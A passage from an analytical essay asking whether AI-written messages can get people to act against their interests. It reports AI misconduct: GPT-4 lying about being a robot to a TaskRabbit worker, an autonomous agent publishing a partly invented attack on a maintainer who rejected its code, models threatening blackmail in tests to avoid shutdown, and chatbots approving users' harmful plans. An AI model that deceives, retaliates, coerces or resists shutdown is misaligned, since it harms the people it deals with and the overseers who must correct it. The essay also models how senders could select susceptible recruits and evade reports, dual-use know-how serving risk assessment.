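Some families say their children had no mental illness. In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, sued OpenAI over his death. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their account that he had used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years, then began discussing Stoic philosophy with it in January and died in April. They say that a police investigation found no history of mental illness and named the long philosophical discussions as a contributing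 factor. A North Carolina couple say that their 13-year-old daughter was healthy before she became obsessed with Gemini on a school laptop, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. If a court confirms accounts like these, it will be harder to argue that chatbots endanger only people who were already ill. But the parents could be mistaken, because depression in teenagers often goes unnoticed, even in attentive families.

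The cases are also highly selected. Lawyers and journalists look for the most shocking conversations, and a conversation in which a chatbot talked someone out of suicide doesn't lead to a lawsuit. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so some users will die by suicide in any given week, and some of those will have discussed it with a chatbot. The chat logs are better evidence than that overlap alone because they record what the chatbot wrote, but they don't establish what the person would have done if it had written something else or if they had never used it.

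To find out how chatbots affect people, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use them, which is difficult. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who used it more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to spend on it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse, and the experiment had no group without a chatbot.

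Chatbots also seem to help some people. For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, the app on which Chail created Sarai. About 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These students had chosen to keep using the app and were judging its effect on themselves, so the survey may overstate the benefits, just as the lawsuits may overstate the harms. Nobody knows whether companion chatbots prevent more deaths than they contribute to.

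That balance matters most for public health. It matters less for whether messages can induce extreme acts, since a chatbot that saves a hundred people might still push one into violence. There is fairly good evidence that this sometimes happens, though no court had established it in any of these cases. People fall in love with chatbots, the chatbots approve of their terrible plans, and some of those people act on them. It would be surprising if the approval never made a difference.

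### Whether someone could aim it

None of the cases shows that anyone could use attachment to make a particular person do a particular thing. The users chose the chatbot, and mostly chose the subject too. A sycophantic chatbot goes along with what its user already wants, but someone trying to control the user would need it to change what they want. A chatbot that agrees with everything may encourage a man who already wants to kill the Queen, but it won't give the idea to someone who has no such wish.

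The alleged missions in the Gavalas case suggest that a chatbot can sometimes direct what a user does. But nobody chose Gavalas as a target, and nobody knows how many other users would have dismissed the missions. The closest thing to a deliberate test is the romance-baiting experiment, in which the AI asked people only to install a harmless app.

The company that runs a companion app would be in the best position to use emotional attachment to get people to act against their interests. Its users already feel affection for the chatbot, and the company has a record of their secrets and can change what the chatbot writes to any of them. If OpenAI could retrain a model to discourage unhealthy attachment, a less scrupulous company could presumably train one to exploit it.

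A companion that suddenly began urging its user towards sabotage could, however, lose the affection that was supposed to make them obey. In February 2023 Replika's owner stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role play, and many users complained that their partner had become a different person. A company could try to avoid this reaction by changing the companion gradually over several months, but no published experiment has tested whether attached users would go along with that.

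## Instructions, payment and threats

People often do what someone asks without liking or agreeing with that person. Employees who think their manager is a fool can still write the report he asks for, because he has a right to ask for it, because they want their wages, or because they could lose their jobs if they refuse.

### Obeying orders

In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told volunteers they were helping with research on memory. An experimenter instructed each volunteer to give a man in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time. The man was an actor and received no shocks. In the first version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the 450-volt switch, although the man had pounded on the wall and then stopped answering.

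The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that volunteers in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments kept giving a stranger what they believed were electric shocks because they identified with the study's scientific purpose and thought it justified the unpleasantness, rather than simply because they were told to. The poor results of blunt orders support this view. The experimenter had a fixed script for people who hesitated, which ended by telling them that they had no other choice and must go on. In a partial repetition that the psychologist Jerry Burger published in 2009, nobody who heard that line continued.

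Distance weakened obedience too. When Milgram's experimenter left the room and gave his instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of volunteers continued to the maximum shock, and some lied to him about how strong the shocks were. An AI system that sends orders as messages would be in the same position. The hoax calls to American restaurants show that people sometimes obey orders given by telephone, but that caller claimed the authority of the police. If Haslam and Reicher are right, an AI would also have to claim someone else's authority, or work for an institution whose purposes people already share.

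Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, put a humanoid robot in the experimenter's place. They used "obedience lite", a milder version of the procedure that stops well short of the strongest shocks. According to Science in Poland, two people withdrew when the robot gave the orders and two when a professor did, all at the seventh button or later. The robot was therefore about as effective as the professor. But a university ran the experiment, and participants may have been obeying the university. On Haslam and Reicher's reading, this result is expected because the scientific purpose was the same whoever gave the orders.

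In a later study at SWPS University in Poland, 63% of participants obeyed a robot that supervised their work, compared with 75% who obeyed a human supervisor. Those working under the robot were also slower and less effective. A person can obey an order and still do the job badly, and a supervisor that can only send messages may not notice.

Both robots were in the room and had the backing of an institution, so neither experiment tested whether people would obey a harmful order sent as text by a program with no authority.

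### Advice to cheat

A message can also give people permission to do what already tempts them. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Reporting a one was worth 50p and reporting a six was worth £3, although only one participant in ten would be paid. The researchers couldn't tell whether an individual had lied, but they could detect lying across a group because honest reports would average about 3.5.

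Most participants first read a short piece of advice urging them either to be honest or to report a high number whatever they had rolled. People had written some of the advice, and GPT-J, a 2021 language model that is tiny by current standards, had written the rest after training on the human examples. The table shows the results for participants who didn't know whether a person or GPT-J had written their advice.

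| Advice | Average number reported | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| To be honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| To be honest, from the AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| To lie, from a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |
| To lie, from the AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |

Advice to lie increased lying, and the AI's advice worked about as well as a person's. The difference between the two in the share of sixes reported may be due to chance. Honest participants would have reported a six, which paid the most, 16.7% of the time. If everyone who rolled a six reported it, about 5% of the others falsely claimed one without any advice, and only about 19% did so after the AI urged them to lie.

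Participants who knew that an AI had written the advice to lie reported 4.61 on average, almost exactly the same as those who didn't know. Labeling messages as AI-generated, a popular safeguard, therefore made no difference here.

The failure of the honest advice matters more for the claim about control, because following it meant forgoing extra money. Only the advice to lie, which people could profit from following, had any effect. The honest advice could have reduced lying, since people who read no advice lied a little. The dishonest advice seems to have given people an excuse to lie. Participants who read it rated lying as more justifiable than those who read the honest advice, at 41 against 28 on a scale of 0 to 100.

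The dice experiment is evidence that AI can encourage people to do something wrong for their own benefit, but not that it can get them to sacrifice that benefit. A modern chatbot in a live conversation would probably have more influence than a paragraph from GPT-J, and Claude has since talked people into giving up part of a £1 bonus.

### AI agents that hire people

Payment is a more dependable motive than advice. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on its model GPT-4 describes a test in which the model needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked, half-joking, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher had carried out steps that the model could not perform on its own, though many people retold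 the story as an AI hiring a human by itself.

Software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani opened RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, in February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). An agent can search profiles, book someone and pay through the site, or post a task and wait for applications. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* lists typical jobs such as picking up packages, attending meetings and taking photographs. In his profile on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, Liteplo claims the site had 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks.

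Independent counts found much less activity. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February, which had places for 12,049 workers. Only 37 listings were marked "completed", and 35 of those showed no filled places. The paper gives inconsistent figures for filled places, but even the highest is less than 3% of the total. One of the researchers did a listed task, following an Instagram page, and received no reply or payment. The Ars Technica reporter worked on the site for two days and also earned nothing.

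It is also hard to tell how many of the employers were AI agents. About a third of the listings (99) came through channels designed for software. One account posted 20 tasks with a typical gap of 28 seconds, which would be fast for a human typist. But a person can use these channels too, and someone with a malicious plan could use software to post the jobs. Workers could not reliably tell the difference, since the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including everyone who had used the software channels.

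The market was still thin in the spring. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 981 listings on 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman, and posters had cancelled 531 of them. After he removed advertisements and other posts that weren't tasks, 779 remained. Of these, 72 came from accounts labelled as agents or bots, which used 20 names in total. Two rival sites were nearly empty, and had four open tasks between them when he checked again in August. His study and the February one both cover what posters asked for, so neither shows how much work people did. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 review of AI agents, says researchers need to repeat the February measurements on other sites and at other times before generalising from them.

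But a few of the requests were worrying. One poster wanted someone to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face. Others wanted workers to impersonate someone in job interviews or open online accounts in bulk. The typical price was $25 per worker. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the listings, with one false alarm. Such rules catch careless posters, but they would be less effective against someone who divided a harmful plan into innocent-looking jobs for people who did not know its purpose.

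An employer who can't see the worker also has to find out whether he did the job. Of the 779 tasks that YeckehZaare examined, 37% asked for photographs as proof and 31% asked for proof of identity. A dishonest worker can fake a photograph, and an AI agent that pays a second person to check on the first can't be sure that the second is honest either. Buyers and sellers can both be cheated in this market, which makes it an unreliable way to control people.

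Someone who photographs a glacier for $10 has not acted against his interests. He has judged that the money is worth the walk, and he is probably right. An AI agent can get people to do many physical tasks this way without harming them. Showing that it can pay people to act against their interests would require cases where workers did things that harmed others or that they would come to regret.

### Violence for hire

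People already commit such acts for pay without AI. In April 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, set up a task force against what it calls violence as a service. Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026) describes criminals using social media and messaging apps to hire people, many of them young, for attacks ranging from assault to murder. The task force's work led to 280 arrests in its first year. In the same period, the task force identified more than 1,400 people linked to this trade (Euronews, 2026).

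States have also recruited saboteurs remotely. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. The organiser, Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old Englishman, had taken on the job in messages with Russia's Wagner Group. A British court later sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

The recruiters in all these accounts are people. The police figures don't count cases in which an AI did the recruiting, so they can't show whether there have been any. They show that premise 4 of the case for control, that people will act against their own interests or do serious harm because of messages, is true for some people when the messages offer money. Nobody has to persuade these recruits to support a cause. A language model can write such messages, so the recruiter probably wouldn't need to be human if someone supplied the money.

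Whether the recruits act against their interests depends on how one judges those interests. A teenager who accepts a fee for an attack presumably thinks he will come out ahead. But he would probably refuse if he understood the risk of prison and could think clearly, and the people who hire him benefit from his misjudgement. Riehle (2025), in *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service*, notes that using young attackers reduces the risk to criminal networks and shields them from the police. If a person's interests are judged by what he would choose when well informed, these are some of the clearest cases of messages getting people to act against their interests, and they occurred outside any experiment.

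These cases are good evidence that messages offering payment can lead someone to do terrible things, but much weaker evidence that they can control a chosen person. A recruiter gets whoever accepts the offer, and the arrest figures leave out everyone who ignored it or reported it to the police. A particular official might refuse out of honesty or because they don't need the money. Someone who accepts might do nothing, or take money from someone else to act differently.

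### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the graphing software matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent with an account called MJ Rathbun. Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month, and its rules require a human who understands any new code to take part in submitting it. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people leave AI agents to work with little supervision.

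In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes what followed. The agent looked into his past work, searched the internet for personal information, and published a 1,100-word post, with some invented details, that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. It linked to the post in a comment under the rejected code, writing "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

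The attack did not get the code accepted. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have rejected it from a human too. The agent published an apology, then kept submitting code to other projects. Its operator eventually came forward anonymously and called the episode a social experiment. After Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, its account on GitHub, the site where the dispute took place, became inactive.

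Nobody knows for certain whether the agent chose to attack him. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, and said their usual instruction about comments was "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's settings included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. Shambaugh found that the agent had published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity, which suggests software working alone. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Willison thought such an agent could plausibly behave this way, but pointed out that its owner could easily have prompted it to.

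Shambaugh first called the attack "ineffectual", then wrote the next day that it had been effective. Both descriptions are fair because he was judging different effects. The post did not change what he did, but about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post. That figure is his impression, not a proper count. A maintainer who cared more about strangers' opinions might have given in.

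Shambaugh was also unusually hard to intimidate. He already knew that the author was an AI agent, so he did not fear that an obsessive stranger might come to his house. He had removed much of his personal information from the internet and had several free hours that day to write a reply. The maintainer whom another agent pressed in AISI's July tests also refused. The two refusals are encouraging, but both came from people whose role involves turning down bad code.

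### When a threat works

Strictly speaking, MJ Rathbun did not coerce Shambaugh, because it published the damaging post without making a threat first. This was bad strategy. A blackmailer keeps the secret for as long as he wants something, but once the post was public, Shambaugh had little to gain by accepting the code.

A threat works only if the target believes the sender can carry it out. Bluffing is risky because a single refusal exposes it, and then nobody has reason to take the next threat seriously. The harm must also be worse than what the sender demands, and the target has to believe that complying will prevent it. An AI blackmailer may have trouble with this last condition, because a victim can't check that it has deleted every copy of a photograph and may decide that paying is pointless.

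An AI agent with internet access can carry out some threats through messages alone, such as publishing a secret or sending it to someone's wife. Shambaugh asks how many people would pay $10,000 to keep an affair quiet, or to stop a false accusation backed by a convincing AI-generated picture. Some surely would, since human blackmailers make money. He also points to tests at Anthropic in which AI models threatened to reveal an affair to avoid being shut down. Anthropic called those scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. The tests show that a model may make such a threat, but because the person threatened was fictional, they don't measure how often a real person would give in.

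Blackmail fits the original claim better than payment or deception in one respect, because the victim knows he is acting against his wishes. A paid worker usually wants the money, and a deceived one thinks he is doing something else. The blackmail victim may still be choosing sensibly between two bad options. If he pays $10,000 to save his marriage, he is worse off than if the threat had never arrived, but perhaps better off than if he had refused. Unlike a deceived person, he also knows he has an enemy, so he has good reason to look for help.

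Threats of violence undermine the claim that AI messages can get people to act against their interests "instead of force". An AI system cannot physically hurt anyone by writing to them. It would need a robot, a hired attacker or an official with the power to make arrests, and the target would have to believe that this person or machine would act. Even if the AI system used only messages, for example to pay one person to threaten another, the threatened person would be obeying because of physical force.

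## Reaching many people and finding the susceptible few

Someone who posts an offer of money for an arson attack needs only one taker, so he can ignore everyone who scrolls past it. AI makes this approach much easier, because a program can write to a million people, each in their own language, and answer everyone who replies. Even a tiny success rate may be enough, as long as the people who don't comply do the sender no harm.

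### One in a hundred thousand

The expected number of acts is the number of people a message reaches, times the share who engage with it, times the share of those who then act. Suppose a message reaches a million people, 1% of them start a conversation, and one in a thousand of those does what the sender asks. The sender can then expect 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10 acts.

Together, the two shares give the probability q that a recipient will act, which here is 1 in 100,000. If people decide independently, the chance that at least one of N recipients acts is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With a million recipients, at least one is almost certain to act, since the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000. But any particular recipient is still 99.999% likely to do nothing, so messaging more people doesn't help a sender who needs a specific person to act, such as the guard at Hinton's big red button.

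Nobody knows q, the share of people who would comply, for a serious act, and experiments of the usual size are too small to measure it. A 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 participants. If a researcher asked that many people to do something terrible and all of them refused, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 26,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a message to a million people would produce nearly 40 acts.

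The formula also assumes that one person's decision has no effect on another's. In practice, an email provider can block a message for everyone at once, and a warning on the evening news can deter thousands of people who might have fallen for the message.

### When people report the sender

Refusals often have consequences. In a hypothetical example, a plotter needs five people, and each person he approaches agrees with probability 0.2. Each refusal has a 0.05 probability of leading to a police report, which would end the plot.

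Each approach therefore has a 0.2 chance of an agreement and a 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 chance of a report. Otherwise the person refuses but keeps quiet, and the plotter asks someone else. Since he can keep asking until someone agrees or reports him, his chance of filling one role before being reported is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.04), or about 0.83. His chance of filling all five is that number to the fifth power, or about 0.40, so the plot fails about 60% of the time even though one person in five is willing to join it.

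The next table gives the results for some other invented values.

| Chance that a person agrees | Chance that a refusal leads to a report | Chance of filling one role | Chance of filling all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 96% | 82% |
| 20% | 5% | 83% | 40% |
| 2% | 1% | 67% | 14% |
| 2% | 5% | 29% | 0.2% |

A longer list of candidates would not improve any of these figures, because the calculation already assumes that the plotter never runs out of people to ask. Reaching many people lets him replace everyone who says no, but each new person he asks might report him.

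He could get round this by running several plots at once. If each of ten plots had a 40% chance of filling all its roles, and a report about one never exposed the others, at least one would be over 99% likely to fill them. But investigators look for links between cases, and ten plots with the same author and the same aim would probably have some. The calculation also overstates his chances because it assumes that everyone who agrees keeps quiet and turns up.

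How much reports matter depends on the crime. In the million-person example, ten people would act, and if 5% of those who refused reported the message, there would be about 50,000 reports. Phishing gangs can keep operating despite many reports, because many work from abroad and no theft depends on the others. A plan that needs five people to act on the same night is much easier to stop. Deceiving people about the task reduces reports, because hardly anyone calls the police about a request to deliver a parcel.

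### Getting strangers to talk

The share of people who engage is the easiest of these inputs to measure. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited Americans to talk to a political chatbot. One version offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (less than 1%) typed at least two statements to the bot.

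If 130 million Americans, about half the country's adults, saw the advertisement and responded at the same rate, about 1.1 million would have such a conversation. In the researchers' experiments, a chatbot shifted support for a policy by about 5 percentage points after five weeks, so they estimate that the campaign would persuade 57,000 people. That could decide a close election if the opinions turned into votes, but it is a very small share of the people who saw the advertisement.

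Chen and colleagues estimated that the chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, depending on how they recruited people, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But they assumed that the chatbot would work as well on the public as on paid participants, while a video would keep only 1% of its effect, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. At the experts' median guess of 14%, video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the uneven treatment and conclude that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods of mass persuasion.

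Their chatbots ran on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are old models now. A newer model would probably do better with the people who talk to it, but they would still have to click on the advertisement first. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose AI beat champion debaters, list reach among the barriers to using it in the real world. They paid their participants to talk, and few people would give a stranger's political message that much time without being paid. Platforms also verify accounts and will probably tighten their checks as AI improves, so a persuasive program may never reach the people it is meant to persuade.

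The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that messages differ far more in reach than in persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely even ten times as persuasive as an average one. A dull appeal from someone with 50 million followers will therefore usually persuade more people than a brilliant one from a new account.

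### What happened in elections

Elections are a good place to look for mass influence, because campaigns spend heavily on it and researchers study the results. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence from the 2024 elections and found that AI had not caused the chaos many commentators predicted. They argue that politicians' own willingness to lie and break other norms mattered much more.

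Skeptics think the main bottleneck is attention. AI can produce any amount of false news, but voters have no more time to read it, and the internet was already full of falsehoods that hardly anyone saw. People who want misinformation can easily find it without AI. Most others rely on a few sources they trust, which lose their audience if a competitor catches them faking stories.

Older research on campaigns supports this scepticism. The political scientists Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the chatbot study, and David Broockman analysed 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, and added nine of their own. Simon and Altay report that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero in both sets. In a later experiment, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal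 effect.

General elections are an unusually hard test of persuasion, because most voters already know which party they prefer and hear constantly from both sides. Kalla and Broockman's experiments also took place before modern chatbots, which have since swayed voters in laboratory conversations. The AI of 2024 was also much weaker than today's. Still, anyone who expects AI to steer a whole electorate has to explain why it would work when billions of dollars in advertising have had so little effect.

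The election results are much weaker evidence about rare acts. The average effect across a million voters could be zero even if ten of them did something extreme, and nobody would notice those ten in a vote count. Simon and Altay argue against the possibility of controlling a population, which barely changes the arithmetic of the arson offer.

### Fitting the message to the person

A sender who can't reach more people might try to make each message more persuasive. Harari expects AI to be convincing because it will know each user's history and sore points, but experiments have produced conflicting results on how much such knowledge helps.

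Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had early OpenAI models write messages for particular kinds of people, such as an iPhone advertisement for someone extraverted and enthusiastic. They ran seven small studies with 1,788 participants. Of the 33 effects they tested of matching a message to its reader, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. People who read an advertisement for a weekend in Rome that suited their personality said they would spend $117 more on the trip than people who read a generic one. The difference was not significant for Nike trainers.

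In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising AI messages made them barely more persuasive. They gave models each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also trained the models on details such as age, gender and party. No version added more than one percentage point to the change in opinion.

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Matz and colleagues asked people how persuasive they found a message or what they would hypothetically pay, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds. Someone can enjoy a phone advertisement that seems written for him and still not want the phone. In a study Matz and colleagues registered in advance, matching messages to the people reading them raised their ratings of the messages but had no significant effect on what they said they would pay.

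Matz and colleagues often compared a message that suited the reader with one written for the opposite type of person, so part of the difference may come from how badly the mismatched message did. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) supports this explanation. In its two studies of donation appeals, wrongly personalised messages consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly personalised messages beat generic ones in only one study. A sender who is likely to misjudge readers may therefore do better with a generic message.

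Hackenburg and Matz's team disagree less than their results suggest. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) discuss an earlier experiment in which political messages were no more persuasive when tailored to people's demographic details. They accept that this doesn't prove personalisation useless, and say that more powerful models or different methods might get better results. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still describes the evidence as mixed. It cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected how far people trusted it, but didn't consistently change what they gave to charity.

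The most impressive result involves real purchases and predates ChatGPT. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017) covers field tests on more than 3.5 million people. According to Scientific American, advertisements that matched people's psychological profiles got 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ones. That increase would be valuable to a shop, but it matters less when the act is rare. A 50% improvement would turn ten acts per million people into 15, while reaching another million people would add ten.

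### Choosing whom to approach

Personalisation experiments test how to word a message for a given reader. A sender could instead search for readers who are likely to comply whatever the wording.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten people in a million would carry out some act if asked. A program flags nine of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. More than 99.9% of the people it flags would refuse, so a flag is almost useless for judging any one person. But it lets the sender write to about 10,000 people instead of a million and lose only one act in ten. If 5% of those who refuse report the message, reports fall from about 50,000 to 500.

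So better selection helps most when refusals are dangerous and contacting more people helps least. Nobody has shown that a program can select people this well for a serious crime. Simon and Altay point out that campaigns' data on voters is often noisy, incomplete or out of date. A program looking for future arsonists would also have few past cases to learn from.

However, people reveal a lot in what they write. Simon and Altay cite experiments in which GPT-4 and similar models guessed people's location and occupation from public text such as Reddit posts. A chatbot company has far more information about its users, and OpenAI already scans conversations for signs of distress so it can respond better. A company with worse motives could use the same kind of tool to find its most vulnerable users.

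A sender can also let people select themselves by opening with a harmless question and making his request only to those who are still talking a week later. People who drop out before then never see the request, so they have nothing to report.

### Swarms of false people

Most research on AI persuasion tests one message or one chatbot at a time. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) is about large groups of AI agents that pose as separate people. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of agents with lasting identities and memories that work towards shared goals while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms.

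A swarm of AI accounts might join a parents' forum and discuss school lunches for months. Then its members begin to mention, each in their own style, that they no longer trust the officials who count the votes. A real parent who would ignore one stranger's opinion may take notice when 12 people she thinks she knows seem to have reached it separately. Schroeder and colleagues call this synthetic consensus. They argue that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence.

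The swarm still has to reach people. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a large propaganda operation on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They expect AI to remove the limits of human labour on such operations, and think agents could find receptive communities and win followers there. But the operation's main weakness was that most people never saw its posts, and adding accounts won't fix that if they mostly interact with each other.

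Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to run millions of small experiments and spread whatever works. This would be much easier for clicks than for rare acts. If one message gets 1 person in 100,000 to act and another gets 2, comparing them reliably would take more than two million people per message. The swarm would probably have to optimise for replies or clicks instead, and substitute measures can mislead. In the petition experiments, the AI that changed the most minds did not collect the most signatures.

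Harassment is a more immediate use. AI could pose as thousands of people and abuse a journalist day and night until she withdraws from public life, without having to persuade her of anything. Scale rarely helps against a chosen person, but it does here because all the messages go to her.

The *Science* article is largely a forecast, and it describes the harms as dependent on how platforms and governments behave. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Mali and Ethiopia, likewise describes swarms' full capabilities as "emerging rather than entrenched". Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordination that is too regular to be chance, but admit that attackers will learn to imitate real crowds. Platforms may also be reluctant to look hard, since fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money.

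### People who already talk to chatbots

A company whose chatbot people already use has far less trouble getting attention. ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users start conversations without being paid to. If its messages persuaded one in 100,000 of them to do something terrible, that would be 8,000 people.

Most of those users want help with an email or a recipe. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for political news and information. The share has probably grown since then, but a chatbot that kept mentioning a candidate when people asked for recipes would annoy them. Outsiders also can't easily pay to have their messages included in these conversations. When Simon and Altay wrote, no AI company had said it would let political groups send users targeted messages through its chatbot.

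The company itself would face fewer obstacles, as would an employee or intruder who could secretly change the model's instructions, but they would have to avoid being noticed. If a chatbot urged all its users to commit sabotage, screenshots would spread widely within hours. A small bias in advice that people had asked for would be much harder to notice, as would a change that affected only a few hundred users whom the company had picked out as susceptible.

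### Rival messages

Persuasion experiments usually present only one side. Outside experiments, an AI that argues for a policy competes with newspapers, friends and other AIs. A second chatbot can undo much of the first one's effect, as happened when researchers had a chatbot correct the conspiracy theories that an earlier one had promoted.

Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that equal access to AI would make such contests fair. If both sides rent AI models from the same few companies, those companies gain power because they decide which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a rich opponent. Schroeder and colleagues do not expect well-meaning swarms to cancel out malicious ones, because outrage spreads better than civil argument and honest groups won't pretend to be people they are not.

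Competition of this kind protects public debate much better than individuals. Political parties spend millions answering each other, but nobody runs a campaign against an offer of money in a private chat. The teenager who receives it will hear arguments against it only if he tells someone.

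## Human resistance, agency and responsibility

A teenager who reads an offer of money for an arson attack can delete it, and most teenagers would. The objection from human agency is that people can resist messages and usually do, and that when people do act on a message, their actions are still their own, so nobody else is controlling them. Experiments and history can test the first claim, while the second is a question for philosophy and law and could be true even if hardly anyone resisted.

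### How people check what they hear

Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, makes the fullest case for resistance in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He gives the name "open vigilance" to the mental checks people use to decide which messages and sources to accept. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that we should expect humans to have evolved such checks because communication lasts only if listeners benefit from it on average. If people had believed everything they heard, liars would have exploited them until they evolved to stop listening.

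People begin by comparing a message with what they already believe. A man who hears that there is an elephant in his garden will doubt it. A good argument or trust in the speaker can overcome that doubt. Trust depends on whether the speaker is likely to know the truth and whether he has a motive to hide it. Mercier gives the example of a brother who is normally trustworthy, but not on whether to fold in a poker game.

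Mercier (2017) reviewed the experimental evidence in *How Gullible Are We?* and concluded that these checks work well. In one kind of experiment he describes, people estimate the length of the Nile and then see someone else's guess. On average they move about a third of the way towards it, which is slightly too little but still reasonable. If the two people can talk, the one who knows more tends to have more influence.

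People also check claims more carefully when more is at stake. Mercier thinks people hold many strange beliefs without letting them affect what they do. Someone who tells everyone that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 is seldom afraid that the CIA will kill him for it. But an employee who has seen his boss shredding documents usually keeps quiet. To get people to act against their interests, a persuader has to give them a belief they will act on, and people are much more careful about accepting those. This fits the conspiracy experiments, in which chatbots raised belief in a theory without clearly making people more willing to post in favour of it.

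Mercier also argues that exhausted or distracted people tend to stop changing their minds altogether rather than absorb whatever they hear. During the Korean War, Chinese and North Korean captors had total control over prisoners' food and sleep. They starved and beat the prisoners and made them study communism for hours, but Mercier recalled in the interview that only about two converted. A larger number, 21 American prisoners, refused to go home in 1953, but several thousand others returned, and most of the 21 eventually left China too.

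He lists many failures of mass persuasion besides American election campaigns. Medieval peasants drove their priests to despair by ignoring Christian teaching. He argues that Nazi propaganda barely changed what Germans thought and did not even make them fond of the Nazis.

We can learn less about chatbots from these examples than it seems. Mercier himself thinks advertising fails because people see a poster on the underground too briefly to take in arguments, and they don't know or trust whoever paid for it. A chatbot has time to give arguments and answer objections. On his theory, people should change their minds in a long conversation full of apparently good reasons, as they did in the experiments.

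### Where the checks fall short

*Not Born Yesterday* opens with Mercier admitting that he was once tricked into giving a stranger 20 euros. The respectable-looking man claimed to be a doctor who had lost his wallet and urgently needed a taxi. He handed over a business card and said his secretary would send the money back, but no such doctor existed.

Mercier stayed vigilant in that conversation, but the swindler had supplied something to satisfy each of his checks. The story was plausible, the card suggested a respectable profession, and the telephone number seemed to offer a way to hold the man to account. People can judge a message only by the signs available to them, and AI has made many of those signs easy to fake, including a colleague's face on a video call.

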